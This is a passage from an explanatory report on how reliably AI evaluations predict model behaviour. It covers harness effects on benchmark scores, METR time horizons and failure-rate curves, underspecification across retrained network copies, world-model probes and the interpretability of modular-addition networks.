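More reasoning did not make up for the difference. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 96.7% in the second harness with reasoning effort set to "none", while the 62.7% came from a run at maximum effort. OpenAI had reported a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). OpenAI has an interest in high scores, but ARC Prize itself published both of Astra's results.

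A reliability profile therefore describes a network and its set-up together. News reports, including TNW's, as it later admitted, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the standard harness. On that harness Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a big improvement. A company considering Astra should look for results from a harness like the one it plans to use.

### How success falls with the length of a task

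Repeated runs predict success only on tasks that testers have already tried. To predict success on a new task, testers need a property of the task that they can measure beforehand. One candidate is how long the task takes a person, because agents generally do worse on tasks that take people longer.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) bases a measure of ability on this pattern. The researchers work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and used 170 tasks, mostly involving software. The shortest tasks, such as spotting the shell script among four file names, take seconds, and the longest takes about 30 hours. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks. The researchers averaged the times of those who succeeded, and estimated the times for 21 tasks themselves. Each AI agent attempted each task about eight times.

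For each agent, they fitted a curve that amounts to

odds of success = (h / t)^β,

where t is the time the task takes a person, and h and β are numbers chosen to fit that agent's results. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. When t equals h the odds are even, so h is the length of task on which the agent succeeds half the time. METR calls it the 50% time horizon. β determines how fast success falls with length, and if it is 1, doubling the length halves the odds.

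OpenAI's o3, the best model in the study, had a 50% horizon of 110 minutes. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, so the 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, so an agent with a two-hour 50% horizon would have an 80% horizon of 20 to 30 minutes. Kwa and colleagues had too little data to measure horizons confidently at very high success rates, such as 95%.

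Human time is also a loose measure of difficulty, since tasks that take people equally long vary widely in how hard they are for models. The time depends on who does the task, too. On a small set of METR's own software problems, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code.

### A constant risk of failure

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed an even simpler curve. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time that a task contains. Its chance of success then falls like the amount of a radioactive substance:

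chance of success = (1/2)^(t/h).

Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The agent's 80% horizon, the task length at which it has an 80% chance of success, is about a third of its 50% horizon, because the chance of completing three such stretches in a row is 0.8³, or about 51%. The 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon about a seventieth, and the 99.9% horizon about one seven-hundredth.

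This curve has one adjustable number where METR's has two, yet Ord judged that it fitted the data roughly as well. He also saw the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of steps in which any one failure ruins the attempt, so longer tasks offer more opportunities to fail. A constant risk would also suggest that agents are bad at recovering from mistakes. People did better on long tasks than a constant risk would predict. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which at constant risk implies about 6% on 12-hour tasks, but their actual success rate was above 20%.

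Ord gave up the hypothesis in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Another analyst had fitted METR's data with the Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long things last:

chance of success = e^(−(t/s)^k).

The number s sets the time scale, and k describes how the risk of failure changes as the task goes on. The risk is constant if k is 1, falls if k is below 1, and rises if it is above 1. The fitted k was below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. Ord concluded that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task.

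Choosing between these curves makes little difference in the middle of the range and a big difference at the ends. Here is an invented agent with a 50% horizon of one hour:

| Success rate | Longest task, constant risk | Longest task, Weibull curve with k = 0.6 | Longest task, METR's curve with β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.3 hours | 7.4 hours | 15.6 hours |
| 50% | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
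| 80% | 19 minutes | 9 minutes | 11 minutes |
| 99% | 52 seconds | 3 seconds | 12 seconds |

The Weibull curve and METR's curve give nearly the same horizon at an 80% success rate, so telling them apart there would take a lot of data. At 99%, their horizons differ by a factor of four. For the curves fitted to METR's real data, Ord puts the difference at a factor of 20, and METR's curve fits only slightly better than the Weibull. He therefore calls the 99% horizons deeply uncertain, although much useful work requires a success rate of at least 99%.

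### Why a falling curve need not mean a falling risk

Ord had already described a flaw in this reasoning in a footnote to his 2025 paper. If the risk is constant within every task but higher in some tasks than others, the average risk over all tasks will appear to fall.

Suppose an agent has a half-life of 10 minutes on hard tasks and 160 minutes on easy ones, and half the tasks of every length are hard.

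| Length of task | Success on hard tasks | Success on easy tasks | Average success | Average expected from the row above at constant risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 50% | 96% | 73% | – |
| 20 minutes | 25% | 92% | 58% | 53% |
| 40 minutes | 6% | 84% | 45% | 34% |
| 80 minutes | 0.4% | 71% | 36% | 20% |

Even if the agent's risk of failure stays constant within each task, the average success rate falls more slowly than a single constant risk would predict, because at longer lengths nearly all the successes come from easy tasks. An analyst who saw only the average would fit a Weibull curve with k below 1 and wrongly conclude that the agent becomes less likely to fail as a task goes on.

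Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, works out exactly how much the curve leaves open. In this model, each task has its own difficulty Z, and the chance of success is

p = e^(−Z(t/s)^k).

Now k describes only how the risk changes within a task, because Z accounts for the differences between tasks. Zhao proves that METR's curve with slope β is compatible with every k that is at least β. If β is 0.8, tasks with a falling risk (k = 0.8), a constant risk (k = 1) or a rising risk (k = 2) can all produce exactly the same curve, given a suitable spread of difficulties. Testing more tasks would make the estimate of the curve more precise but wouldn't help to distinguish between these values of k.

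### What repeated runs can add

Running each task twice provides the missing information. If the two runs are independent, the chance that both succeed is p², which is

e^(−2Z(t/s)^k).

The chance that two runs of a task both succeed equals the chance that a single run succeeds on a task of the same difficulty that is 2^(1/k) times as long. With a constant risk (k = 1), succeeding twice on a one-hour task is exactly as likely as succeeding once on a two-hour task. The equivalent task for a single run is about 1.4 hours long if k is 2, and about 2.4 hours long if k is 0.8.

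For an agent with β = 0.8, both runs would succeed on 33% of tasks at the 50% horizon if k is 0.8, 36% if k is 1, and 43% if k is 2. More agreement between runs indicates a rising risk of failure. When the risk rises, success on tasks of a given difficulty drops abruptly from likely to unlikely at some length. Most tasks are well short of that length or well past it, so repeated runs usually give the same result.

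Zhao's method assumes that runs are independent given the task's difficulty, and that the spread of difficulties is the same for short and long tasks. To interpret k as a change of risk within a task, we must also assume that a task that takes a person an hour is like the first hour of a longer one. We can't test this last assumption with METR's data, because they never include the same task at two lengths. Without that assumption, a k above 1 might only mean that difficulty for the agent grows faster than human time.

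### The reanalysis of METR's runs

Zhao applied the method to the two sets of runs that METR has published, which cover 170 and 228 tasks. The method estimates 1/k, which is below 1 if the risk rises during a task and above 1 if it falls. No model had a 95% interval entirely above 1 in any of the main analyses, so the repeated runs provide no evidence that risk falls during tasks. The table counts the leading models (those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes) whose interval lay entirely below 1.

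| Runs and tasks included | First data release | Second data release |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs from batches started at different times | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| All pairs, on tasks with times measured from people | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| All pairs, on tasks with estimated times | – | 0 of 6 |

The second row guards against shared server problems, which may cause runs that start together to fail together even when the task isn't the cause. Their results would then agree more often, which would look like a rising risk.

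The last two rows are the best reason for caution. In the second release, nine of the ten leading models appear to have a rising risk when the analysis includes every task, but none do when it is limited to either the timed tasks or the estimated ones. Smaller samples give wider intervals, but the estimates also moved towards 1. The median over all the models with enough data was 0.66 on all tasks, 0.78 on timed tasks and 0.98 on estimated ones. Part of the apparent rise may therefore come from mixing two kinds of task, although Zhao has not identified the cause.

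Zhao also assumes METR's form for the overall curve and does not correct for the large number of intervals. The paper is a single-author preprint, and Zhao states that AI assistants did much of the mathematics, wrote the code and drafted the text, which Zhao then checked. Readers can verify the central formula in a line or two, but the results from METR's data need an independent check.

Zhao cites other analysts who also found that runs of the same task tend to have the same outcome. Drew Nguyen and William Fithian found that all runs had the same outcome in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Alfredo Agustín Merlet Echavarría found that the 50% horizon for succeeding in four runs out of four is about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than for succeeding in a single run. In Zhao's model, a constant risk would make it four times shorter.

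Differences between tasks of the same length also affect what a horizon means. An 80% horizon can be the length at which an agent succeeds in 80% of runs over all tasks, or the length at which it has an 80% chance of success on a typical task. According to Zhao, Jonas Moss found that the choice of definition changes the horizon by about a factor of ten.

### The same kind of task at several lengths

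An experiment that varies the length of one kind of task can test more directly whether the risk of failure per step is constant. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, gave nine models artificial tasks of varying length. In one, the agent follows a hidden chain of links by calling a tool at every step. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded every time on chains of two and four steps, 87% of the time on eight steps and 13% on sixteen. If the risk per step were constant, its 87% success rate on eight steps would imply about 76% on sixteen. Several other models' success rates also fell faster than a constant risk predicts.

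Mittal also reports that accuracy on single steps fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. This is weaker evidence, because an early mistake can make later steps wrong even if the agent has not become more likely to make new mistakes.

The study has other weaknesses. It is another single-author preprint, and the models were not among the most capable of 2026. The success rates for the chains are all multiples of one fifteenth, so each probably comes from only 15 attempts. Mittal predicts 42% success on eight-step tasks from an average reliability of 61% per step, but the formula in the paper, 0.61⁸, gives about 2%. Averaging the eight-step predictions over models and tasks with very different reliabilities could give 42%, which would be the same mixing effect that misled analysts of METR's curve.

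### Rating what each task demands

Tasks of equal length differ so much in difficulty that it makes sense to describe them in more detail. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents 18 rubrics for rating a question from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven concern abilities such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and understanding other people's beliefs, and five concern areas of knowledge. The last two rate how unusual the question is and how long it would take a competent person (the task length). A nineteenth number measures how hard it is to get the right answer by guessing.

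They applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. GPT-4o rated the questions because paying people for nearly 290,000 ratings would have been very expensive. On a sample, its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the consensus of five people.

The ratings can be used to define a model's ability much as METR defines a horizon. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions rated no higher on any other scale. Llama-3.1-405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of the natural sciences. Adding hundreds of hard questions to a benchmark would lower the model's average score but should leave this number about the same.

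Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each of 15 language models to predict its success on individual questions. Each predictor was a random forest, which combines the votes of many simple decision trees, and its only input was the 19 numbers for a question. They compared these predictors with two others that used the question's text. One was a random forest that used an average of word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. The other was a language model with eight billion weights that they fine-tuned to predict success.

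The table gives the AUC, computed here over pairs of one success and one failure. The calibration error, in brackets, is the average gap between the predicted and actual success rates, in percentage points. Both are averages over the 15 models, weighted towards the more accurate ones.

| Basis of the prediction | Other questions from the same tasks | Tasks left out of training | Benchmarks left out of training |
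|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.839 (1.1) | 0.810 (2.2) | 0.747 (3.7) |
| Word embeddings | 0.805 (3.2) | 0.740 (4.7) | 0.480 (11.4) |
| Fine-tuned language model | 0.840 (4.3) | 0.788 (7.5) | 0.692 (12.1) |

On familiar tasks, the fine-tuned model ranks questions as well as the demand ratings do, though its percentages are less accurate. The ratings have a clearer advantage on new benchmarks, where the word embeddings do slightly worse than guessing. The embeddings probably capture a question's topic, which helps predict success only as long as the same topics stay easy or hard. Once the ratings existed, training a predictor on them took four seconds on a laptop processor, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for the fine-tuned model.

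The ratings predicted success less well for o1, the most accurate of the 15 models, than they did on average. On new benchmarks, their AUC for o1 was 0.710, barely above the fine-tuned model's 0.704. For GPT-4o, the figures were 0.826 and 0.740. Zhou and colleagues attribute the weaker result to a shortage of very hard questions and gaps in the range of demands that the 20 benchmarks cover. They expect a more varied collection to improve the predictions, but they had not tested this.

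On familiar tasks, GPT-4o was the most predictable of the 15 models, even with the two methods that don't use its ratings. Those ratings may partly reflect which tasks are hard for GPT-4o itself, but that can't be the whole reason it was so predictable.

A predictor can have a low calibration error and still give a user little information about a single question. If a model gets 84% of questions right, a predictor that outputs 84% every time is perfectly calibrated on similar questions but has an AUC of only 0.5. The ratings do much better, with an AUC of 0.747 on new benchmarks, but when one answer is correct and another is wrong, they still rank the two in the wrong order about a quarter of the time. That may be good enough to decide which of two models should answer a question, or which answers to check first, but not to leave every answer with a high predicted chance of success unchecked.

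Microsoft's *Accelerating Foundation Models Research* lists the work as published in *Nature* in April 2026. Microsoft's *ADeLe* also claims that the method explains differences in performance, but accurate predictions alone do not establish this. The figures above come from the 2025 preprint, whose 15 models are well behind the best of 2026. Each new model needs its own predictor, trained on that model's results on rated questions. So far the rubrics cover only text, and few of the questions require a model to act and respond to what happens. The scores therefore provide little evidence about how well the same ratings would predict the success of agents like those in METR's study.

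## Networks with the same test scores that behave differently elsewhere

Ratings, task lengths and repeated runs are all used to predict a network's success from its earlier results. But networks with the same results can behave quite differently on inputs that those results don't cover. Researchers have shown this by training many copies of one network. They have also taken networks that pass a standard test and checked whether they learned the street map or physical law underlying the test.

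### One hundred copies of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) took 100 copies of Google's language model BERT, all with the same pretrained weights, and fine-tuned them (trained them further) on the same labelled examples. The copies differed only in the order of those examples and in the random starting weights of a small final layer.

The copies had to read two sentences and decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. "Finally she turned back to him", for instance, implies "She turned to him". On 9,815 ordinary examples, all the copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of copies gave the same label 93.1% of the time on average.

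The researchers then used HANS, a collection of sentence pairs built to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. This assumption fails for "The doctor visited the lawyer", which doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". The table covers pairs on which this shortcut gives the wrong answer.

| First sentence | Second sentence, which doesn't follow | Lowest score | Average | Highest score |
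|---|---|---|---|---|
| The senators mentioned the artist. | The artist mentioned the senators. | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. | The doctors saw the manager. | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| The actors called the banker who the tourists saw. | The banker called the tourists. | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. | The presidents saw the tourists. | 12% | 45% | 72% |
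| The senators were helped by the managers. | The senators helped the managers. | 0% | 1% | 4% |

Guessing would score 50% on HANS, because the only choice is whether or not the second sentence follows from the first. A copy that scores near zero on pairs where the shortcut gives the wrong answer is therefore applying the shortcut almost every time. On pairs where the shortcut gives the right answer, every copy scored at least 93%.

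Chance in the choice of test sentences can't explain this spread. The scores in the first row have a standard deviation of 17 percentage points, and chance would produce only about 4 points even on a test of 100 such sentences. Small differences on an ordinary test, however, can come mostly from chance. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tunings of the smaller version of BERT on a different task. Their error rates had a standard deviation of 0.80 points on the test set, but an estimated 0.21 points over the whole distribution from which the test set was drawn. For the larger version, the estimated standard deviation over the whole distribution was 2.08 points, so some networks do differ noticeably even on ordinary inputs.

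McCoy and colleagues suspect that many different settings of the weights fit the training examples about equally well, and that small random differences determine which one a copy ends up with. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work that supports this. We can picture training error as the height of a landscape in which each point is a setting of the weights. The copies that rely on shared words lie in one valley, and the copies that handle word order better lie in another.

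### Underspecification

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many networks that do about equally well on new data like the training data. This is a problem in practice when those networks behave differently on other data, because the usual test gives developers no reason to choose one over another.

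One of their examples is a standard model of epidemics, which has no neural network in it. Early in an epidemic, the number of infected people grows at a rate of

β − 1/D,

where β measures how fast the disease spreads and D is the average number of days that a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine this difference but not β and D separately. A growth rate of 0.1 a day fits β = 0.2 and D = 10, but it fits β = 0.6 and D = 2 just as well. In a city of a million people, the first pair of values gives a peak of about 153,000 people infected at once, and the second a peak of about 15,000.

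Underspecification differs from a fault that the training data force on every copy. If doctors have drawn ink around the skin lesions they consider cancerous, a network needs to use the ink to get the best possible score on those photographs, so every copy with that score will have the same fault. In an underspecified problem, a network without the fault could have scored just as well. The BERT experiment shows why it helps to train several copies. All 100 failed on the passive sentences, so the random choices in fine-tuning can't explain that failure, but they do explain why one copy got 66% of the swapped sentences right and another got none.

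D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines all the random choices in training. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on far more images. They tested both sets on ImageNet and on images with the strongest levels of the artificial damage described earlier.

| Test images | ResNet-50: average accuracy | ResNet-50: standard deviation | BiT: average accuracy | BiT: standard deviation |
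|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 75.9% | 0.1 points | 86.2% | 0.1 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points | 55.5% | 0.8 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points | 46.2% | 1.9 points |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points | 72.3% | 0.2 points |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied over 20 times as much on pixelated images as on undamaged ones, and a copy's accuracy on undamaged images didn't reliably predict its accuracy on damaged ones. Pixelation lowered their average accuracy by 56 points, but the copies differed from each other by only a few points. Underspecification explains why some copies lost less accuracy than others, but most of the loss was common to all of them.

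The researchers fine-tuned ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, then tested them on 3,712 standard images and 287 images from a type of camera that the training data didn't include. The copies' AUCs varied more on the new camera. Scores vary more on small samples, but even allowing for this, so large a difference would arise by chance only about 0.7% of the time. Two of the copies had similarly accurate confidence levels on all four familiar cameras, but the accuracy of those levels clearly differed on the new camera. A similar experiment on skin conditions gave weaker evidence. Accuracy varied more than chance would suggest for one of the four skin types examined (p = 0.03), but one such result could easily arise by chance when checking four groups.

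A clinic with the new camera therefore can't rely on a test of another copy, even if the same developer made both copies with the same data and code. D'Amour and colleagues conclude that a result on this kind of test applies only to the particular set of trained weights tested, and that claims about a design require tests of several copies. They add that if many copies have the same ordinary accuracy, a developer can pick the one that does best with the new camera without giving up accuracy elsewhere.

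### A street map from taxi directions

A single network can also do well on a standard test without learning what the test seems to measure. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes language models trained on directions through Manhattan. Each training example gave a starting point, a destination and the compass direction of every step in between. One model learned from shortest routes and another from random ones. Both almost always chose a legal next turn, and the first model found the shortest route for 97% of new trips.

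Choosing legal turns is weaker evidence of a good map than it seems. The researchers illustrate this with a version of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, even though it keeps no record of the board. Two different boards can allow the same sequences of more than a hundred moves before the difference between them affects which moves are legal.

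The researchers therefore looked at longer continuations. A taxi can reach the same corner by many routes, and the legal ways to continue from there don't depend on which one it took. They counted a turn as allowed if the model gave it a probability above 1%. They then checked whether the model allowed the same continuations after two different routes to the same place, and whether the continuations it allowed in different situations differed as the legal ones do. Finally, they forced detours by sometimes replacing the model's turn with another legal one.

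| Measure | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random routes |
|---|---|---|
| Next turn is legal | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| Same continuations allowed after two routes to the same place | 10% | 50% |
| Differences between situations that the model recognised | 20% | 100% |
| Valid trips without detours | 99% | 99% |
| Valid trips, 1% of turns replaced | 69% | 99% |
| Valid trips, 10% of turns replaced | 8% | 100% |
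| Valid trips, 50% of turns replaced | 0% | 97% |

The shortest routes in the training data averaged about 40 steps, so replacing 1% of turns would affect only about a third of trips. The success rate fell by 30 points, which suggests that a single detour usually made this model fail.

To draw the map implied by a model's directions, Vafa and colleagues generated 6,400 trips and fitted streets to them. Their program kept Manhattan's real intersections and added an invented street only where no real street fitted the directions. Each intersection could have only one street in each direction, and no street could exceed a set length. The map for the model trained on random routes had streets labelled "northwest" that ran east, and others that would have needed flyovers.

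The researchers tested whether a model with a good map could produce the same mess by making occasional random errors. They added random errors to correct directions at this model's error rate. The map drawn from these directions was much closer to the real one, so the model's errors weren't just random.

Even so, the drawing may not match anything inside the model. Many maps can fit the same set of directions, and the program's rules help decide which one appears. The researchers got incoherent maps with other settings too, but a model can produce inconsistent directions without containing any map. The drawing is also a poor guide to whether a model will fail in use, since the impossible streets above came from the model trained on random routes, which coped well with detours.

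The other model was trained only on shortest routes, so it may have had trouble with detours simply because trips with a wrong turn were unfamiliar. A driver with an accurate map would still find the way, so the failure is evidence that the model didn't have one, but it doesn't show what the model had learned instead.

### Large language models

Repeating the BERT experiment with a large language model would be very expensive, especially if every copy needed its own pretraining. D'Amour and colleagues did this on a small scale with the larger version of BERT, which has 340 million weights. They pretrained it five times and fine-tuned each result 20 times. All 100 copies scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on the ordinary test of sentence pairs. Their scores on HANS varied widely and had a correlation of only 0.07 with their ordinary scores. The random choices in pretraining also had effects that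 often persisted after fine-tuning.

Later evidence is less direct. In the 2025 study mentioned earlier, language models' results on one kind of unfamiliar data didn't reliably predict their results on another. Underspecification could explain this, but so could other causes.

Vafa and colleagues also gave eight large language models puzzles about three people in three seats. When the clues determined every seat, GPT-4 always answered correctly. The researchers then gave the models pairs of incomplete clue sets that left exactly the same seatings possible, and asked which further statements could be true. GPT-4 treated both members of a pair alike only about 21% of the time. The best of the eight, Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion weights, did so 53% of the time.

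This shows that a model can get a perfect score on a puzzle and still give inconsistent answers to a closely related one. But it compares one model's results on two tasks, and all eight models date from 2024 or earlier, so it gives little indication of how much the random choices in training matter for the language models of 2026.

### Planetary orbits without the law of gravity

Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Newton's law of gravitation explained the ellipses and also applied to problems that Kepler's rules didn't cover. It gives the force between two bodies as

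F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that predicts orbits has learned anything like this law. They trained one on ten million simulated solar systems, and its predictions of the planets' positions had an R² above 0.9999.

To find the law that the network implied, the researchers fine-tuned it to predict forces and applied symbolic regression to its predictions. Symbolic regression is a computer search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, here using the two masses and the distance between them. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, all wrong. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The same search found Newton's law every time when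 they applied it to a simpler predictor that received the true masses, positions and velocities, so it was able to find the law in good predictions.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the network, because it had to infer from the orbits information that the simpler predictor was given. A planet's mass may have been impossible to infer, because a light planet and a heavier one follow almost the same path around a star. Vafa and colleagues partly dealt with this by including two correct force values from each test orbit in the fine-tuning data, which left distance as the main thing that varied. They also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the search again found a wrong formula.

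The strange formulas are weaker evidence than the prediction errors. Symbolic regression returns a formula even when the predictions follow no simple rule, so we can't conclude that the network calculates cosines of cosines. Fine-tuning also changes the weights, and a different method might have made better use of what the network had already learned.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the way the network received positions. The original researchers had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own list of initially random numbers. The lists for neighbouring intervals were therefore as unrelated at first as those for distant ones, and the network had to learn from examples which intervals were close together. After training, a weighted sum of those numbers recovered the coordinates only roughly, with an R² of 0.86, and a network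 that represents distances badly will have trouble calculating a force that depends on distance.

The researchers trained new networks on exact coordinates, with some noise added to make the networks more stable. Some networks had access to only the last two positions of a planet, and others had access to the last 100. The researchers then used probes to look for the force and for the size and shape of the ellipse.

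| Positions the network could see | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The networks that saw 100 positions also made better predictions. So the earlier failure doesn't show that this type of network can't represent the force, but it is now clearer that a network can predict orbits well by fitting an ellipse, without relying on the force.

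The two studies asked slightly different questions. Liu and colleagues looked for the force inside networks but didn't fine-tune them to predict it, so they didn't test whether a network would use it in a new task. They also used simpler orbits, all with the same central mass, so the networks didn't need to work out any masses.

### What wider tests can expose

Researchers found all these differences by running another test, and the original tests would have exposed them if they had included swapped sentences, pixelated images or forced detours. But it is hard to think of the right test beforehand, and a network's score on one extra test is little help in predicting its score on the next. Among the 100 copies of the larger BERT, scores on HANS had correlations of at most about 0.2 with scores on tests involving spelling errors, negation and other changes.

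These cases show that particular test records were incomplete, but they don't show that every possible record would be. The researchers' theory of street maps and board games suggests that some would be complete. It builds on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which implies that if two situations in such a system really differ, some finite sequence of moves is legal in one but not in the other. In the tall version of Connect 4, for example, a tester can expose the random program by playing until a column fills up.

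If two networks give different outputs for some input, testing them on that input will reveal the difference. Testing every input would therefore reveal every difference in outputs, but this is rarely practical. Manhattan's 4,580 intersections, for example, allow about 21 million combinations of start and destination, and detours add more. Even two networks that give the same output for every input could calculate those outputs differently.

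## What studies of a network's internal workings add to testing

Researchers have studied whether networks that give identical answers can work differently inside by using a task small enough to test completely, addition modulo 113. The network receives two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and must give the remainder when their sum is divided by 113, so the right answer for 100 and 50 is 37. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs, and a computer can run a small network on all of them in moments. The results show every pair the network gets wrong, but not how it computes its answers.

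### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, on 30% of the pairs. The network, which had roughly 230,000 weights, eventually got nearly all the other pairs right too. The researchers then worked out its method by studying its weights and the numbers it computed internally, an approach known as mechanistic interpretability.

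The network places the numbers around a circle, as on a clock face. It represents a number a by the two values

cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113.

Here k is a whole number, called the frequency, that sets how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 wind around the circle.

To add a and b, the network combines their values according to two rules from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

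sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

The results give the position of a + b on the circle. Going past 112 leads back to the start, so 150 lands on the same spot as 37 and the network never has to divide by 113. It then gives each possible answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c)),

which is 1 for the right answer and lower for every other.

A single frequency barely separates the right answer from some wrong ones. With k = 14, eight steps make almost exactly one full turn, so an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, while the right answer scores 1. The network therefore adds up the scores for five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the one that is off by 8 would score about 1.4.

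These waves might fit the network's internal numbers without affecting its answers. To check, Nanda and colleagues changed the trained network and measured its loss. The loss is near 0 if the network gives the right answer a probability near 100%, and 4.73 if it gives all 113 answers the same probability. In the table, "neurons" are the 512 units of the network's main layer.

| Change to the trained network | Loss |
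|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with trigonometric formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Remove everything except the five frequencies from the output scores | 0.00000007 |
| Remove the five frequencies from what the neurons pass on | 5.27 |

Removing the five frequencies makes the network do worse than guessing, but it does slightly better than the intact network when it keeps only those five. This is strong evidence that the trigonometric account covers nearly everything that helps the network add.

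Knowing the algorithm also let the researchers follow its development. After about 1,400 passes through the training pairs, the network had memorised them but still failed on the other pairs. Over the next 8,000 passes, the trigonometric algorithm gradually formed in the weights, while results on the other pairs hardly improved. Then accuracy on those pairs rose sharply. Someone watching only the test scores would have missed the algorithm's development. But the researchers couldn't have used the five frequencies to predict the jump, because they had identified them from the finished network.

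### Two algorithms or one

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add modulo 59. One used ordinary attention, in which a transformer computes how much weight to give each part of the input. The other gave every part the same fixed weight. Both networks got every held-out pair right and arranged the numbers in circles, but the researchers concluded that the networks used the circles differently.

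They use the name "Clock" for the method that Nanda and colleagues found, and attribute it to the network with ordinary attention. They argue that the other network uses a method they call the "Pizza", which takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies towards 2, and the midpoint of 7 and 9 lies towards 8, directly opposite. Both pairs add up to 4 on the clock, and both midpoints lie on the same line through the centre. Each answer has its own line, so the network can get the answer from the line the midpoint is on.

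The method has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are different. In the score for answer c, this weakness appears as an extra factor that shrinks to zero as the two numbers approach opposite positions:

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

Zhong and colleagues tested this by removing all but one of the circles from each network. The supposed Pizza network's accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it failed completely at particular differences between a and b, as the formula predicts. With three circles it got 91.4% right, so the circles had compensated for one another's errors. The other network's accuracy did not depend on the difference, and it got every answer right with three circles. When intact, the two networks could not be distinguished by their answers.

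In two later papers, overlapping groups of researchers dispute that these are different algorithms. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, describe both as versions of one strategy, in which each frequency narrows the answer down to a group of numbers and only one number belongs to every group. Modulo 91, for example, 10 is the only number that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. Since the moduli 59 and 113 are prime, the networks can't use exact groups, so McCracken and colleagues propose that they use approximate ones.

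In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) downloaded two of the networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, a Clock and a Pizza, and looked at the numbers entering the neurons. In both networks, these numbers form the same disc of midpoints. The team found the same similarity across hundreds of networks of their own, and conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

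Part of this dispute is about how much detail the description of an algorithm should include. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also trained networks that keep the two inputs separate at first, and these form a doughnut instead of a disc. They still count this as the same algorithm, because flattening the doughnut gives the disc. The rest is factual. Anyone who says the Clock and Pizza networks work alike has to explain why removing circles affected them so differently.

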